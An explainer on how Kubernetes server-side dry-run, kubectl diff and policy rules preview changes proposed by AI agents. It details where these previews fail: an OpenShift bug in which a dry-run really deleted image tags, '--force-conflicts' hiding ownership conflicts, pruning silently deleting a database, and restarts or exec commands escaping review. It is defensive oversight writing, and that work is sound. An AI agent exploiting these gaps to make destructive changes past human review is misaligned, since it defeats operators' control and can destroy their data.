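# Server-side dry-run and kubectl diff as checks on Kubernetes changes proposed by AI agents

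## How a change reaches a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running applications on a group of machines, called a cluster. It starts the applications, keeps a set number of copies running by replacing any that fail, and routes network traffic to them. Engineers control a cluster by sending requests to its programming interface, the Kubernetes API, mostly through a command-line program called kubectl.

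Some teams now let an AI agent send those requests. An agent is a language model that calls tools, which here read or change a cluster. An agent can correct a faulty setting or delete a database in seconds, which is a good reason to make it show the proposed change, meaning the exact request it would send, before anything runs. Three checks preview the change. A server-side dry-run puts the request through the cluster's own processing without saving the result. A diff lists the differences between the object that a dry-run returns and the live object, which is the object as the cluster holds it now. A policy verdict is the result (allow, warn or deny) of applying a written rule to the proposed change.

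All three checks run before the change takes effect, so they can show only the consequences that Kubernetes has computed by then, which are a small share of the total.

### The example cluster

For example, an online shop runs its software in one cluster, in a namespace called "shop". A namespace groups related items and sets a boundary for permissions. This one holds two applications. The checkout application handles purchases and runs as three identical copies. Its database, orders-db, runs as two copies, each with a 100 GiB volume on a disk that the shop rents from a cloud provider.

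Kubernetes represents every piece of this as an object, which is a record in the API with a type, a name and a set of fields. A Pod is the object for one running copy of an application. Checkout's three Pods come from a Deployment, an object that holds a template for the Pods and the number of them to run. An autoscaler raises that number under load and never lowers it below three, and a Service gives the Pods one stable network address. The database uses a StatefulSet, which resembles a Deployment but gives each copy a fixed name and its own storage.

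The Kubernetes documentation defines an object as a "record of intent". In most objects, a field called spec holds the intent and another, status, holds the current state. Checkout's spec sets three replicas. If one Pod crashes, its status drops to two, and Kubernetes automatically starts a replacement. Users therefore submit a desired state, usually written in a text file called a manifest, and rarely give the cluster direct instructions.

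Controllers, which are programs that watch objects and act to make the cluster match them, carry out the rest of the change. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat, which switches the heating on and off until the room reaches the set temperature. A cluster runs dozens of controllers, each with a narrow job. Each controller works out only its own next step. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* (2026) corrects the common misconception that Kubernetes computes the full sequence of steps when a user submits a change. At that point, the cluster has no list of consequences that a preview could print.

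### One request, stage by stage

Suppose checkout runs version 2.4 of its image, the packaged program from which its containers start, and the agent has to move it to 2.5. The change touches one line of the Deployment's Pod template. It travels as a single HTTP request:

```
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/checkout
```

The request goes to the API server, which receives every request to read or change objects and stores the result. *What happens inside the Kubernetes API server?* (Polencic, 2026) describes the stages that follow. Their order affects what a preview can show.

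The API server first authenticates the caller using a client certificate, a token or some other credential. It tries each configured method until one succeeds, and if none does, it rejects the request with HTTP error 401. Successful authentication produces a username. Kubernetes keeps no database of human users, but it does keep objects called service accounts for programs. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* describes these as non-human accounts that programs inside and outside the cluster can use. The shop has given its agent its own service account, shop-agent.

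The second stage, authorization, decides whether shop-agent may make this change. Most clusters use role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator writes a role, which lists verbs and the types of object they apply to, and binds it to an identity. To change checkout's image, shop-agent needs a role that allows the verb "patch" on Deployments in the shop namespace. Without one, the API server returns error 403. RBAC checks the verb, type, namespace and name, but not the content of the change. A role that lets the agent patch checkout's image therefore also lets it set the replica count to zero.

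The next stage, admission, is the first to check the content of a write. Plugins, webhooks and policies can alter or reject the write at this stage. Plugins are part of the API server, webhooks are separate programs that it calls over HTTP, and policies are rules that it evaluates itself. Read requests skip admission. For a patch, the API server merges the change into the current Deployment before passing the merged object to admission.

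The part of admission that alters objects runs before the part that rejects them. If the shop's security team runs a webhook that rewrites every image address to point at an internal copy of the registry, the Deployment will contain a different address from the one the agent requested. This is ordinary behaviour in a large cluster, and it is the main reason to have the server process a proposed change instead of assuming that the cluster will end up matching the agent's manifest.

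Then the API server validates the result, checking that types are correct, required fields are present, and no forbidden edits were made. Polencic gives the example of a faulty webhook that changes a replica count of 3 to the word "three", which validation would catch. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* confirms that this step comes after all alterations and before the webhooks that can reject the change. Kubernetes' overview of API access simplifies the order by placing validation after all of admission.

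The last part of admission can only accept or reject a request. Its rules check whether a well-formed request is acceptable in this cluster. For example, a plugin that is on by default enforces resource quotas, and a company might add a rule that every Deployment must carry a particular label, or that images may come only from its own registry. A single rejection ends the request. Nothing can alter the object after this point, so these rules apply to its final form, including any changes the webhooks made.

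If the change passes every rule, the API server writes the Deployment to etcd, the cluster's database, with a new resource version, a string that changes with each edit. kubectl then prints that the image has been updated, although all three checkout Pods are still running version 2.4.

### Where a dry-run stops

A server-side dry-run follows this same path but stops just before the write to etcd. According to the Kubernetes API documentation, "Every stage runs as normal, except for the final storage stage". The API server returns the object it would have stored or the error that would have stopped the request.

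That makes a dry-run a good test of everything up to storage. For checkout's new image, it would show a missing permission, the rewritten registry address and any rejection by a rule. But controllers start work when a stored object changes, and a dry-run stores no change, so its result doesn't show what controllers would do.

In the real run, controllers carry out most of the change. They keep connections open to the API server, which sends them each change to the objects they watch. When the Deployment controller receives the new template, it creates a ReplicaSet, an intermediate object that maintains a given number of identical Pods. The ReplicaSet controller then creates a Pod. The scheduler assigns the Pod to a machine, and the kubelet, a program on that machine, starts the containers. Once the Pod is ready, another controller adds it to the list of addresses behind the Service, and traffic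 begins to reach it.

The Deployment controller repeats this until version 2.5 has replaced 2.4. With the default settings and three replicas, according to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, at least three Pods stay available throughout and at most four exist at once, not counting those already shutting down. The same guide's event log for a three-Pod web server records six scaling steps over ten seconds, alternately adding a new Pod and removing an old one. The cluster made the many requests behind these steps itself, after a single request from the user.

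Those later requests pass through the same stages as the first. When the ReplicaSet controller creates a Pod, the API server authenticates the controller, checks its permissions and runs admission on the Pod. Some webhooks apply only to Pods. Istio, a widely used networking tool, uses one to add an extra container to each Pod. A dry-run of the agent's request would return an object without that container, because the request concerned a Deployment.

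*Deployments* shows the limit more plainly with an example in which a user mistypes the version number 1.16.1 as 1.161. The result is still a valid image name, so the API server accepts it and kubectl reports success. The first new Pod fails to download the image, which does not exist, and the rollout stalls with three old Pods still serving and one new Pod stuck. A dry-run would also have reported success, unless someone had installed a rule that looks images up in the registry.

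### How an agent sends the request

An agent reaches the API server in one of two ways. It may have a shell in which it types kubectl commands, as an engineer would:

```
kubectl set image deployment/checkout checkout=registry.example.com/checkout:2.5 -n shop
```

The agent's developers may instead give it a tool, a function with a name such as "update_image", whose code calls the API through a client library. Either way, the API server receives HTTP requests, and only the identity used to send them can indicate that the sender is a language model. That identity may be a service account like shop-agent. An agent working in an engineer's own terminal will usually have the engineer's credentials and permissions.

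One command may involve several requests. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) records the traffic when a user changes the image in a manifest and submits it with the usual command, "kubectl apply". kubectl fetches two schema documents and the current Deployment, then sends a PATCH. Only the PATCH goes through admission and changes anything. If a manifest covers several objects, kubectl sends a separate write for each, because the API can't apply them in one transaction. If the third of five writes fails, the first two remain in effect.

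The choice between kubectl and a custom tool also affects how the agent learns of mistakes. By default, kubectl requests strict validation, so the API server rejects a change that contains a misspelled field name. When a program calls the API directly, the server by default drops the unknown field, accepts the rest and returns a warning. The agent sees that warning only if the tool passes it on.

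### Three classes of effect

Updating the image for checkout changes one field in one Deployment and replaces three Pods. Only the field change appears in the object that the API server stores in response to the request. Some controllers also manage resources outside the cluster by calling storage services and cloud provider APIs, so an edit to a Kubernetes object can cause one of them to create or delete a real disk.

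The proportions shift a good deal with the request:

| Request | The named object | Other objects | Outside the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| New image for checkout | One field of the Deployment changes | New ReplicaSet, three new Pods; three old Pods go | Nothing from Kubernetes itself, though the new code may act on other systems |
| Delete the checkout Deployment | The Deployment goes | Its ReplicaSets and Pods go; the Service and autoscaler stay, with nothing behind them | Nothing from Kubernetes itself |
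| Delete the shop namespace | The namespace goes | Everything in it goes, including orders-db and its claims on storage | Possibly the two 100 GiB disks, depending on the storage settings |

The second row follows from owner references, which are fields that identify the object a ReplicaSet or Pod depends on. The third row follows because deleting a namespace deletes every object inside it.

Recovery gets harder from left to right. A colleague can restore a Deployment from its manifest in a minute, and the controllers will then recreate its Pods. The orders on a deleted disk aren't in any manifest and can only be restored from a backup. Yet the request to delete the namespace is about as short as the request to change an image, and it names a single object. Before approving either request based on a preview, a reviewer needs to know which of the three classes of effect the preview shows.

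## What a server-side dry-run does

A server-side dry-run is an ordinary write request with one addition, the query parameter dryRun=All. The API server accepts the parameter on the four HTTP verbs that modify objects: POST creates an object, PUT replaces one, PATCH edits one and DELETE removes one. To preview checkout's move to version 2.5, the agent sends the request it would send anyway, to a slightly longer address:

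```
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/checkout?dryRun=All
Content-Type: application/strategic-merge-patch+json

{"spec": {"template": {"spec": {"containers": [
  {"name": "checkout", "image": "registry.example.com/checkout:2.5"}
]}}}}
```

A dry-run request must include `dryRun=All` in its URL. Kubernetes also accepts a bare `?dryRun` with no value, but it then runs the request for real. A developer who builds these URLs by hand inside an agent's tool could easily make that mistake, and the status code wouldn't reveal it, because a dry-run returns the same code as a real request.

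Commands that don't write an object have no dry-run mode. For example, "kubectl exec" runs a command inside a container, so an agent that uses it to run an SQL statement against orders-db gets no preview from Kubernetes.

### The response

The API server processes the request up to the point of storage, filling in defaults for missing fields along the way, and returns the resulting object. Shortened, the response for checkout looks like this:

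```
200 OK

{
  "kind": "Deployment",
  "metadata": {"name": "checkout", "namespace": "shop",
               "resourceVersion": "48211", ...},
  "spec": {
    "replicas": 3,
    "template": {"spec": {"containers": [
      {"name": "checkout", "image": "mirror.example.com/checkout:2.5", ...}
    ]}}, ...
  },
  "status": {"replicas": 3, "readyReplicas": 3, ...}
}
```

The image address differs from the one in the request because the security team's webhook rewrote it. The resource version is still that of the live object. *KEP-576* (2018), the Kubernetes design proposal for server-side dry-run, specified that a dry-run update should leave the resource version unchanged because no new version exists.

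The API server copies the status block from the live object, so the three ready replicas in it are Pods running version 2.4. An agent that reads "readyReplicas: 3" and reports that version 2.5 is healthy has misread the response.

An agent using kubectl runs a server-side dry-run by adding the flag "--dry-run=server". By default, kubectl then prints a one-line message that the image has been updated, followed by "(server dry run)". The agent learns from this only that the API server accepted the request. To see the object itself, it has to add "-o yaml".

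The full object is worth reading because merging and defaults can produce values that aren't in the manifest. Suppose checkout's manifest sets three replicas, and the agent deletes that line because the autoscaler manages the number. When kubectl applies the edited manifest, the merge removes the field from the live object, and the API server sets it to the default of one. Two of the three checkout Pods would stop before the autoscaler restored the minimum. The dry-run response shows this change as "replicas: 1", even though the edited manifest doesn't set a replica count.

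### Client-side dry-run

With `--dry-run=client`, kubectl prints what it would send without asking the API server to process it. This is useful for generating a manifest to edit, but it is a weak check on a change.

A change of label shows the difference. Every Deployment has a selector, which identifies its Pods by their labels, and Kubernetes forbids changing the selector once the Deployment exists. Suppose the agent renames checkout's label from "checkout" to "checkout-web" throughout the manifest, in both the selector and the Pod template. The file is consistent and correctly formatted. The client-side dry-run reports success:

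```
$ kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml --dry-run=client
deployment.apps/checkout configured (dry run)
```

With "--dry-run=server", the same command fails with an immutable-field error for the selector. Enforcing that rule requires comparing the new object with the old one during validation, which only the API server does. The agent's reaction to the error also matters, because the usual workaround is to delete the Deployment and create it again, which takes checkout offline for a while.

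Client-side dry-run also skips the cluster's own admission rules. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* adds that only the server validates the names of custom resources, the object types that users add to a cluster. According to the same article, even an expert can't reliably predict the stored object from the manifest, because webhooks may overwrite values and the order of a list after a merge can be hard to know.

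Agents are prone to choosing the weaker, client-side dry-run by accident. The "--dry-run" flag was originally an on/off switch for the client-side check, and for a time the server-side check had its own flag, "--server-dry-run", which is now deprecated. The Kubernetes proposal kept the old meaning for existing scripts, so both a bare "--dry-run" and "--dry-run=true" select the client-side form. A language model trained on years of older tutorials may well write one of those. It is safest for the agent's tool to add "--dry-run=server" itself, so that the model can't choose the form.

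### Values that will differ in the real run

Some fields in a dry-run response are placeholders. The API server generates them afresh for each request, so the real run will probably produce different ones. The Kubernetes API documentation warns against relying on these:

| Value in the response | Why the real run differs |
|---|---|
| Name, if the manifest asks for a generated one | The API server adds a random suffix each time |
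| UID, the object's unique identifier | It is random for every new object |
| Creation and deletion timestamps | They record the time of the request |
| Resource version | It changes only when the API server stores the object |
| A Service's address and ports | The API server assigns them when it creates the Service |
| Any field set by mutating admission | The plugin or webhook may compute a different value next time |

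Generated names can break an agent's plan. Suppose the agent wants to run a one-off database migration as a Job, an object that runs a Pod until its work is done, and the manifest asks for a generated name beginning with "orders-migrate-". The dry-run might return "orders-migrate-x7k2p". If the agent then plans to create the Job and read the logs of orders-migrate-x7k2p, the second step will fail because the real Job will have a different suffix. The 2018 proposal would have left generated names and UIDs blank in dry-run responses to avoid this confusion.

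The last row of the table is more of a problem, because seeing what admission does to an object is one of the main reasons to run a server-side dry-run. Whether the preview matches the real change depends on the webhook. The one that rewrites checkout's image address applies a fixed rule, so it will produce the same address in the dry-run and the real apply. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a badly designed webhook that adds a container whose name ends in the current time, so the name in the preview won't match the one created later.

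Even correctly written webhooks can give different results on different runs. Kubernetes doesn't guarantee the order in which mutating webhooks run, so when two of them set the same field, the final value may come from either one. An administrator can also configure a webhook so that the API server ignores its failures. If such a webhook is down during the dry-run and back up for the real request, the stored object will contain changes that the preview didn't show.

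### Webhooks with side effects

The API server can't control what a webhook does with a request. Most webhooks only inspect the object and return a response, but others also change something elsewhere. For instance, the shop might have one that records every image change in an inventory database. If that webhook handled a dry-run like any other request, the database would list a release that never happened.

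Some of Kubernetes' built-in plugins had the same problem. The plugin that enforces resource quotas adjusts a namespace's remaining allowance during admission, before the API server stores anything. An agent that previewed the same new Pod fifty times could have used up the quota without creating any Pods. The developers therefore had to make such plugins recognise a dry-run, and all the built-in ones now do.

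For webhooks, the API server relies on a declaration. The configuration of each webhook has a field called sideEffects, which currently takes one of two values:

- **None** means that calling the webhook never changes anything elsewhere.
- **NoneOnDryRun** means that the webhook may make such changes, but suppresses them during a dry-run.

The API server marks each request it sends to a webhook as a dry-run or a real one. The inventory webhook can read that mark, skip the database entry and still approve or reject the change.

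If a webhook that applies to the request has made neither declaration, the API server doesn't call it and the dry-run fails, according to the Kubernetes guide to webhooks. Failing is better than the alternatives, because calling the webhook could change something and skipping it would return a result that missed one of the cluster's checks.

A user reported this problem in a thread on Elastic's support forum, *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*. ECK is Elastic's software for running its search engine on Kubernetes. The user's dry-run failed with an error that the admission webhook "does not support dry run", and the cluster listed the `sideEffects` field of nine ECK webhooks as "Unknown". According to the reply, ECK's Helm chart, a packaged installer, would have set the field correctly, but the user had installed ECK from a single manifest that also had to work on Kubernetes versions too old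 to have the field. The user therefore had to edit the webhook definition by hand.

The current version of the webhook API no longer accepts "Unknown", according to the field description that Materialize, a database company, reproduces in its code documentation. Webhooks created through an older version may still have that value.

Such an error comes from a fault in the webhook's configuration and doesn't show whether the proposed change is valid. The API server might well accept the change in a real run. An agent that misunderstands this may rewrite a correct manifest, or give up on the preview and send the change anyway. The agent should instead report the webhook's name to whoever runs the cluster.

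The opposite mistake, declaring `None` when the inventory webhook does write to its database, is harder to notice. The API server can't verify the declaration, so the webhook will write to the database on every dry-run.

A manifest that describes several objects can also fail a dry-run even though a real run could succeed. Each dry-run starts from the actual state of the cluster, so it doesn't include the effects of earlier steps in the same plan. For example, an agent might prepare a file that creates a namespace called "shop-test" and a copy of checkout inside it. The dry-run of the namespace succeeds, but the API server doesn't store the namespace. The dry-run of the Deployment then fails because shop-test doesn't exist.

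### From proposal to stable feature

Kubernetes developers proposed server-side dry-run in June 2018 so that users could send a modifying request and learn whether it would succeed, and what would result, without making the change. The proposal gave webhooks a yes/no field called dryRunnable, which defaulted to "no". The released feature uses sideEffects instead, so instructions that mention dryRunnable are out of date.

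Server-side dry-run appeared in Kubernetes 1.12, off by default, and became a beta feature, on by default, in 1.13. Sources differ on when it became stable. Kubernetes (2020), the announcement of version 1.18, lists it among the features that had graduated to stable. The project's table of feature gates, the switches that turn features on and off, shows it as beta through 1.18 and stable from 1.19. The current API documentation also gives 1.19, which is the better-supported answer. The difference has little practical effect, since any cluster from 1.13 onwards has the feature on unless an administrator disabled it.

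### The dry-run that deleted an image tag

Kubernetes guarantees that a dry-run stores nothing and has no other side effects. On OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes, that guarantee failed for one type of object.

In Red Hat's bug report OCPBUGS-35855, which concerns OpenShift 4.15, the reporter found that a server-side dry-run deleted an image stream tag, OpenShift's named reference to a container image. The reporter was testing deletion with oc, OpenShift's counterpart to kubectl, on the tag for version 1.11 of a Java base image. The tag was still there after a client-side dry-run. With "--dry-run=server", oc printed that it had deleted the tag, followed by "(server dry run)", and the tag was gone when the reporter looked again.

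The reporter then ran the same two commands on a Secret, a standard Kubernetes object for storing credentials, and neither command deleted it. oc's message had the same form in each case, so the output didn't show that one deletion was real.

The difference comes from which program handles the object. The main Kubernetes API server handles Secrets itself, but it forwards requests for some other types, including OpenShift's image types, to an extension API server, a separate program with its own storage code. According to Red Hat's follow-up report OCPBUGS-62875, nobody had connected the dry-run option to the storage code of the image API servers. They received the parameter, ignored it and carried out the request.

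Kubernetes' own tests would not have caught this. The 2018 proposal describes tests for every known Kubernetes type, and OpenShift's image types aren't among them. An extension API server has to implement dryRun=All itself.

Red Hat's *Release notes* for OpenShift 4.20 report a fix for dry-run deletion. That release uses Kubernetes 1.33, so the fault persisted for many versions after server-side dry-run became stable. The fix was incomplete at first, as a follow-up report showed that creating an image stream, the object that groups image tags, with `--dry-run=server` really created it. According to OpenShift's changelog, the change for that report passes the dry-run option to all create calls, which suggests that `oc` had been omitting it from some requests. Red Hat later opened another ticket, *Add imagestream update dryrun test*, to cover updates.

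The bug was narrow, and Red Hat rated it "Moderate". It doesn't affect the shop's Deployment, StatefulSet or Service, which are all standard types. But a team might reasonably let its agent run any command with `--dry-run=server` without asking, because such commands are supposed to change nothing. On an affected OpenShift cluster, that rule would have let the agent delete image tags unsupervised. Permissions wouldn't have stopped it, because an agent allowed to dry-run a deletion is also allowed to perform it.

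Before adopting such a rule, an administrator can run "kubectl get apiservices" to see which parts of the API extension servers handle. It makes sense to test a dry-run on a disposable object in each of those parts and check that the object hasn't changed.

### What a success proves

A successful dry-run of checkout's new image proves that the API server would have accepted this exact request from shop-agent at that moment. A different request needs its own dry-run, even if it is meant to achieve the same result.

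A successful dry-run also doesn't guarantee that the real request will be saved. The request could conflict with someone else's edit when it reaches storage, or the server could lose power before saving it. These failures are rare and usually obvious, since the agent gets an error or no reply.

More often, problems arise after Kubernetes stores a change, when controllers act on it. Knative, a system that runs web services on Kubernetes, normally looks up the exact image behind a version tag and checks that the new service is ready. A dry-run skips both steps, according to Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*. A successful dry-run is therefore no evidence that version 2.5 of checkout can process a purchase.

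A dry-run of a destructive request, such as deleting the shop namespace, will also succeed if shop-agent has permission to make the request and no rule forbids it.

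## What kubectl diff shows

A server-side dry-run of checkout's new image returns the whole Deployment, which can run to well over a hundred lines, without marking the line that changed. The command "kubectl diff" takes the same manifest files as "kubectl apply" and shows which lines applying them would change.

### Why it compares the live object with the future one

Kubernetes developers started from four versions of an object's configuration that a tool could compare. Kubernetes' *KEP-491* (2020), the design document for the command, lists them:

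- the manifest file as it stands now
- the file as someone last applied it, which kubectl keeps in an annotation (a free-text field) on the object
- the live object
- the future object, as the API server would hold it after an apply

The developers at first thought it was useful to compare every pair of object versions. After trying this in an alpha version, they chose to compare only the live object with the future one, because that shows exactly what will change in the cluster.

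The live checkout Deployment contains dozens of values that nobody wrote in the manifest, such as defaults and the status block, and a webhook has changed its image address to point at the internal registry. Comparing the manifest directly with the live object would report all of these as differences, although an apply would change none of them.

Comparing the new file with the last applied one shows only the agent's edits and misses any changes made in the cluster since. A LearnKube tutorial demonstrates the danger with a Deployment of three replicas. It raises the count to five with the same kind of request an autoscaler sends, then applies the original file again, and the count drops back to three without a warning. Comparing the files would have shown no difference because they are identical, but before the second apply, the live object had two more replicas than the future one.

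### The five steps

KEP-491 describes the procedure for each object in the manifest:

1. kubectl fetches the live object.
2. It prepares an apply request with the dry-run parameter, so that the API server will return the future object.
3. It inserts the live object's resource version into that request. If the object has changed since step 1, the API server rejects the request.
4. It saves the live and future objects as two files.
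5. It runs the standard "diff" program on the files, or another program that the user has chosen.

Without step 3, a colleague's edit made between the fetch and the dry-run would appear in the output as part of the agent's change. When the API server rejects the request, kubectl starts again from step 1. In release 1.28 of the command's source code (Kubernetes, 2017), it makes up to four attempts, the last of which leaves out the resource version and prints a warning that the object "keeps changing, diffing without lock". The same code never inserts the resource version when the user requests server-side apply. The check covers only the time between the fetch and the dry-run, so a colleague can still edit the object after the agent has printed the diff.

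The command's accuracy depends on the server-side dry-run in step 2. The first alpha version, released in December 2017, calculated the future object on the user's machine, and the developers required a switch to server-side dry-run before beta. This dependence creates a risk described in KEP-491. If a bug makes a dry-run save its result, "kubectl diff" will save it too. OpenShift's image tags later had such a bug.

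An error on one object also prevents kubectl diff from showing changes to the others. In the 1.28 code, kubectl compares the files only after it has processed every object, and an error stops it before that point. A manifest that creates the namespace shop-test and a copy of checkout inside it therefore produces an error and no diff, even for the namespace.

### Exit codes and Secrets

A program that runs "kubectl diff" can learn the outcome from its exit code. The current reference page, Kubernetes' *kubectl diff*, defines three cases:

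| Exit code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Applying the manifest would change nothing |
| 1 | kubectl found differences |
| Above 1 | kubectl or the diff program failed |

`kubectl diff` exits with code 1 when it finds differences, but most command-line programs use 1 for a failure, so an agent's shell tool may label a successful diff as an error. The agent might then try to fix a correct manifest or skip the preview. The tool should translate the exit codes before the model sees them. It should also treat any code above 1 as a missing preview, because a program that reads only the printed changes may mistake an error for an empty diff.

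Secrets need special handling because the output goes into the agent's transcript. kubectl replaces their values with asterisks and marks a changed value as "before" and "after", so a reviewer can see that a password changed without seeing the password. Newer releases have a "--show-secrets" option that turns the masking off, though the 1.34 edition of Kubernetes' *kubectl diff* doesn't list it. There is little reason to let an agent use this option.

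In the 1.28 code, kubectl diff masks only a Secret's "data" field, but the annotation that holds the last applied file can contain the same values. The diff program prints a few unchanged lines around each change, so the output for an edited label on a Secret can include that annotation. Corgea, a software security company, describes a similar leak in Argo CD, a tool that keeps clusters in line with files in Git. Argo CD's masking missed the copy of the annotation in the dry-run result.

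### Reading the diff for checkout

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to release version 2.5 of checkout and open port 9090 for metrics. The agent starts from a file written for a test environment, which has one replica and no memory limit:

```
spec:
  replicas: 1
  ...
      containers:
      - name: checkout
        image: registry.example.com/checkout:2.5
        ports:
        - containerPort: 8080
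        - containerPort: 9090
```

The manifest last applied to the shop had three replicas and a memory limit of 512 MiB. Shortened, the output of "kubectl diff" is:

```
--- /tmp/LIVE-183/apps.v1.Deployment.shop.checkout
+++ /tmp/MERGED-297/apps.v1.Deployment.shop.checkout
-  generation: 41
+  generation: 42
 ...
-  replicas: 3
+  replicas: 1
 ...
-      - image: mirror.example.com/checkout:2.4
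+      - image: mirror.example.com/checkout:2.5
 ...
         - containerPort: 8080
           protocol: TCP
-        resources:
-          limits:
-            memory: 512Mi
+        - containerPort: 9090
+          protocol: TCP
+        resources: {}
```

A minus marks a line from the live object, and a plus marks a line from the object as it would be after the change. A reader can recognise only the replica change as destructive from the text alone, since it would stop two of the three Pods serving customers. The diff can't show that the autoscaler would later restore them. It does show that the memory limit would be removed, but not that a memory leak in version 2.5 could then starve other Pods of memory on the same machine.

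The image line shows which version will run, but not that Kubernetes will replace all three Pods. The reader has to know that any change to the Pod template causes this.

The rest of the diff is mostly noise. The API server raises the "generation" counter whenever the spec changes. It also added "protocol: TCP" to the new port by default and put an empty "resources" block where the deleted limit had been. These lines are harmless, but they appear next to the deleted limit, so a reviewer who has learned to skip defaults could miss the deletion.

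The diff is more reliable than the manifest here because omitting a field from the manifest can have two different effects. According to the Kubernetes guide to managing objects with files, kubectl clears a field that was in the last applied file and is missing from the new one. If the field was in neither file, kubectl leaves the live value unchanged. If a colleague had set the memory limit directly on the cluster with "kubectl set resources", applying the same manifest would have kept it, and the diff would not have shown it.

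Changing a list can delete entries that nobody meant to remove. When a manifest changes a container's start-up arguments, kubectl replaces the whole list, which removes any argument that an engineer added directly to the live object, perhaps to get through an incident. The diff shows this removal as a minus line unrelated to the agent's task. A reviewer should ask about every minus line that the agent's explanation doesn't cover.

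If kubectl diff shows only added lines, the object doesn't exist yet. When the task was an update, this usually means the agent has the wrong name or namespace. Both appear in the file names at the top of the output.

### Conflicts over a field

The shop's autoscaler and the agent both write to checkout's replica count. By default, kubectl works out the patch itself and overwrites the live value without failing, even if another program set it. LearnKube's lost replicas came from this default mode.

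With the option "--server-side", kubectl uses server-side apply, in which the API server merges the manifest and records which program, called a field manager, set each field. If a manifest gives a different value to a field that another manager owns, the API server returns a conflict. Suppose the autoscaler owns checkout's replica count because it scaled checkout during a sale. Running "kubectl diff --server-side" on the agent's manifest then fails without printing a diff, and the error names the field, ".spec.replicas", and its current manager.

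In the 1.28 code, kubectl diff treats a field conflict as if the object had changed during the comparison. It tries four times and warns that the object "keeps changing" before it reports the conflict. An agent could easily conclude that it should wait and retry, which wouldn't help.

LearnKube lists three ways to resolve the conflict. The agent can drop the field from its manifest and leave it to the autoscaler, which is the right choice here. It can set the same value as the other manager, so that both own the field. Or it can add "--force-conflicts", which changes the value and takes ownership of the field from the other manager. The error message from "kubectl apply" suggests "--force-conflicts" first, and a model that follows error messages literally may choose it.

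Forcing also hides the conflict from the preview. With "--force-conflicts", the diff shows the replica count going from 3 to 1, as in the example above, but not that the autoscaler would lose ownership of the field, because kubectl hides ownership records unless the user adds "--show-managed-fields". With kubectl, a user can force either all fields or none, a limitation that a Kubernetes blog post (2022) complains about. The API does let a custom tool decide field by field. A team that wants conflicts to reach a human should have the agent's tool reject "--force-conflicts".

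The preview and the real command need to use the same mode, because client-side and server-side apply can merge the same manifest differently. Kubernetes' *KEP-3805* (2023) sets out a plan to make server-side apply the default for both "kubectl apply" and "kubectl diff", but as of June 2026 LearnKube still describes client-side apply as the default.

Field ownership blocks only other apply requests. LearnKube used `kubectl patch` to raise the replica count from three to five on an object created with server-side apply, and there was no conflict.

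### Objects missing from the files

A plain "kubectl apply" does not delete an object when its manifest is removed. If the agent removes the file for orders-db and applies the rest, the database keeps running, and the diff correctly shows no change to it.

The "--prune" option of "kubectl apply" deletes previously applied objects that the current files no longer include. In 2019, "kubectl diff" could not show these deletions. It now has its own "--prune" option, which prints each object that pruning would remove as a block of minus lines.

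The agent has to pass the same options to kubectl diff and kubectl apply. Suppose the shop keeps its manifests in two folders, "checkout" and "database", and every object has the label "team=shop". The agent runs an apply with "--prune -l team=shop" on the checkout folder alone. The orders-db StatefulSet has the label but no manifest in that folder, so kubectl deletes it. The Kubernetes guide warns against running a pruning apply on a subfolder for this reason. A diff with the same options would show all of orders-db as minus lines, while a diff without "--prune" would show only the checkout edits.

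Pruning previews have other weaknesses:

- As of Kubernetes 1.37, both of kubectl's pruning methods are still alpha. The newer one tracks a named set of objects, called an ApplySet, and "kubectl diff" lists no option for it.
- In the 1.28 code, if kubectl can't work out what pruning would delete, it prints a warning and carries on. The diff then looks complete, with some or all of the deletions missing.
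- The same code prints pruned Secrets without masking their values.

The Kubernetes guide recommends "kubectl delete -f" instead. That command deletes the objects described in a given manifest file, so it is more explicit about which objects will be deleted. This is good advice for an agent, although "kubectl diff" then can't show the deletion.

### Changes that aren't an apply

"kubectl diff" needs a manifest as input. Deleting, restarting or scaling the checkout workload, or running "kubectl exec" in one of its containers, involves no manifest, so the diff has nothing to compare.

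Agents do a lot of their work this way. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents diagnose and repair failures on a live Kubernetes cluster. It has 90 problems, such as a service with a wrong network port, and each agent attempted every problem three times with and without unrelated disturbances. The agents were Stratus, which specializes in operations work, and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Between 4.5% and 11.9% of their tool calls were kubectl commands classed as writes in the study. The table gives shares of those commands in the runs without disturbances.

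| Agent and model | Most common write command | "delete" | "apply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | patch, 39% | 9% | 8% at most |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | patch, 41% | 6% | 6% at most |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | rollout, 35% | 7% | 5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | rollout, 33% | 5% | 5% at most |

(Clark and colleagues list only the five most common commands for each agent. Where "apply" isn't among them, its share can't exceed that of the fifth.)

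So a rule that the agent must run `kubectl diff` before every `kubectl apply` would have covered fewer than one write command in ten. Deletions were at least as common as applies. These figures come from emergency repairs, where a quick patch or restart is the natural choice, and from models that newer ones have since replaced. An agent that makes routine releases from files in Git would use `apply` far more. The benchmark's largest application also has only 40 services.

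The study also counts "kubectl exec" as a read. It was Codex's third most common read command, making up 7% of its reads and about 4% of all its tool calls. Many of those commands probably only read something, but the category would also include one that deletes rows from orders-db.

A team can cover most of the patches by repeating the five steps in the agent's own tool. The tool fetches the live object, sends the patch with `dryRun=All` and the resource version, and compares the result with the fetched object. This works for `patch`, `set` and `scale`. The agents in SREGym ran between 5.5 and 14.5 read commands for every write, so adding a fetch and a dry-run before each write would hardly slow them down.

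`kubectl diff` works less well for a restart. `kubectl rollout restart` writes the current time into an annotation on the Pod template, which makes the Deployment controller replace every Pod. The diff would show only an added timestamp, which looks unimportant. A tool that presents the diff should therefore flag any change to the Pod template as a replacement of all the Pods.

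## What a policy verdict adds

In the diff for checkout, the drop from three replicas to one appears among harmless changes, and a reviewer would have to notice that line to stop the change. A policy verdict shows whether a written rule allows the change, so catching a danger that somebody has described in advance no longer depends on a reviewer noticing it. If a rule requires every Deployment to have at least two replicas, this change is denied with a reason.

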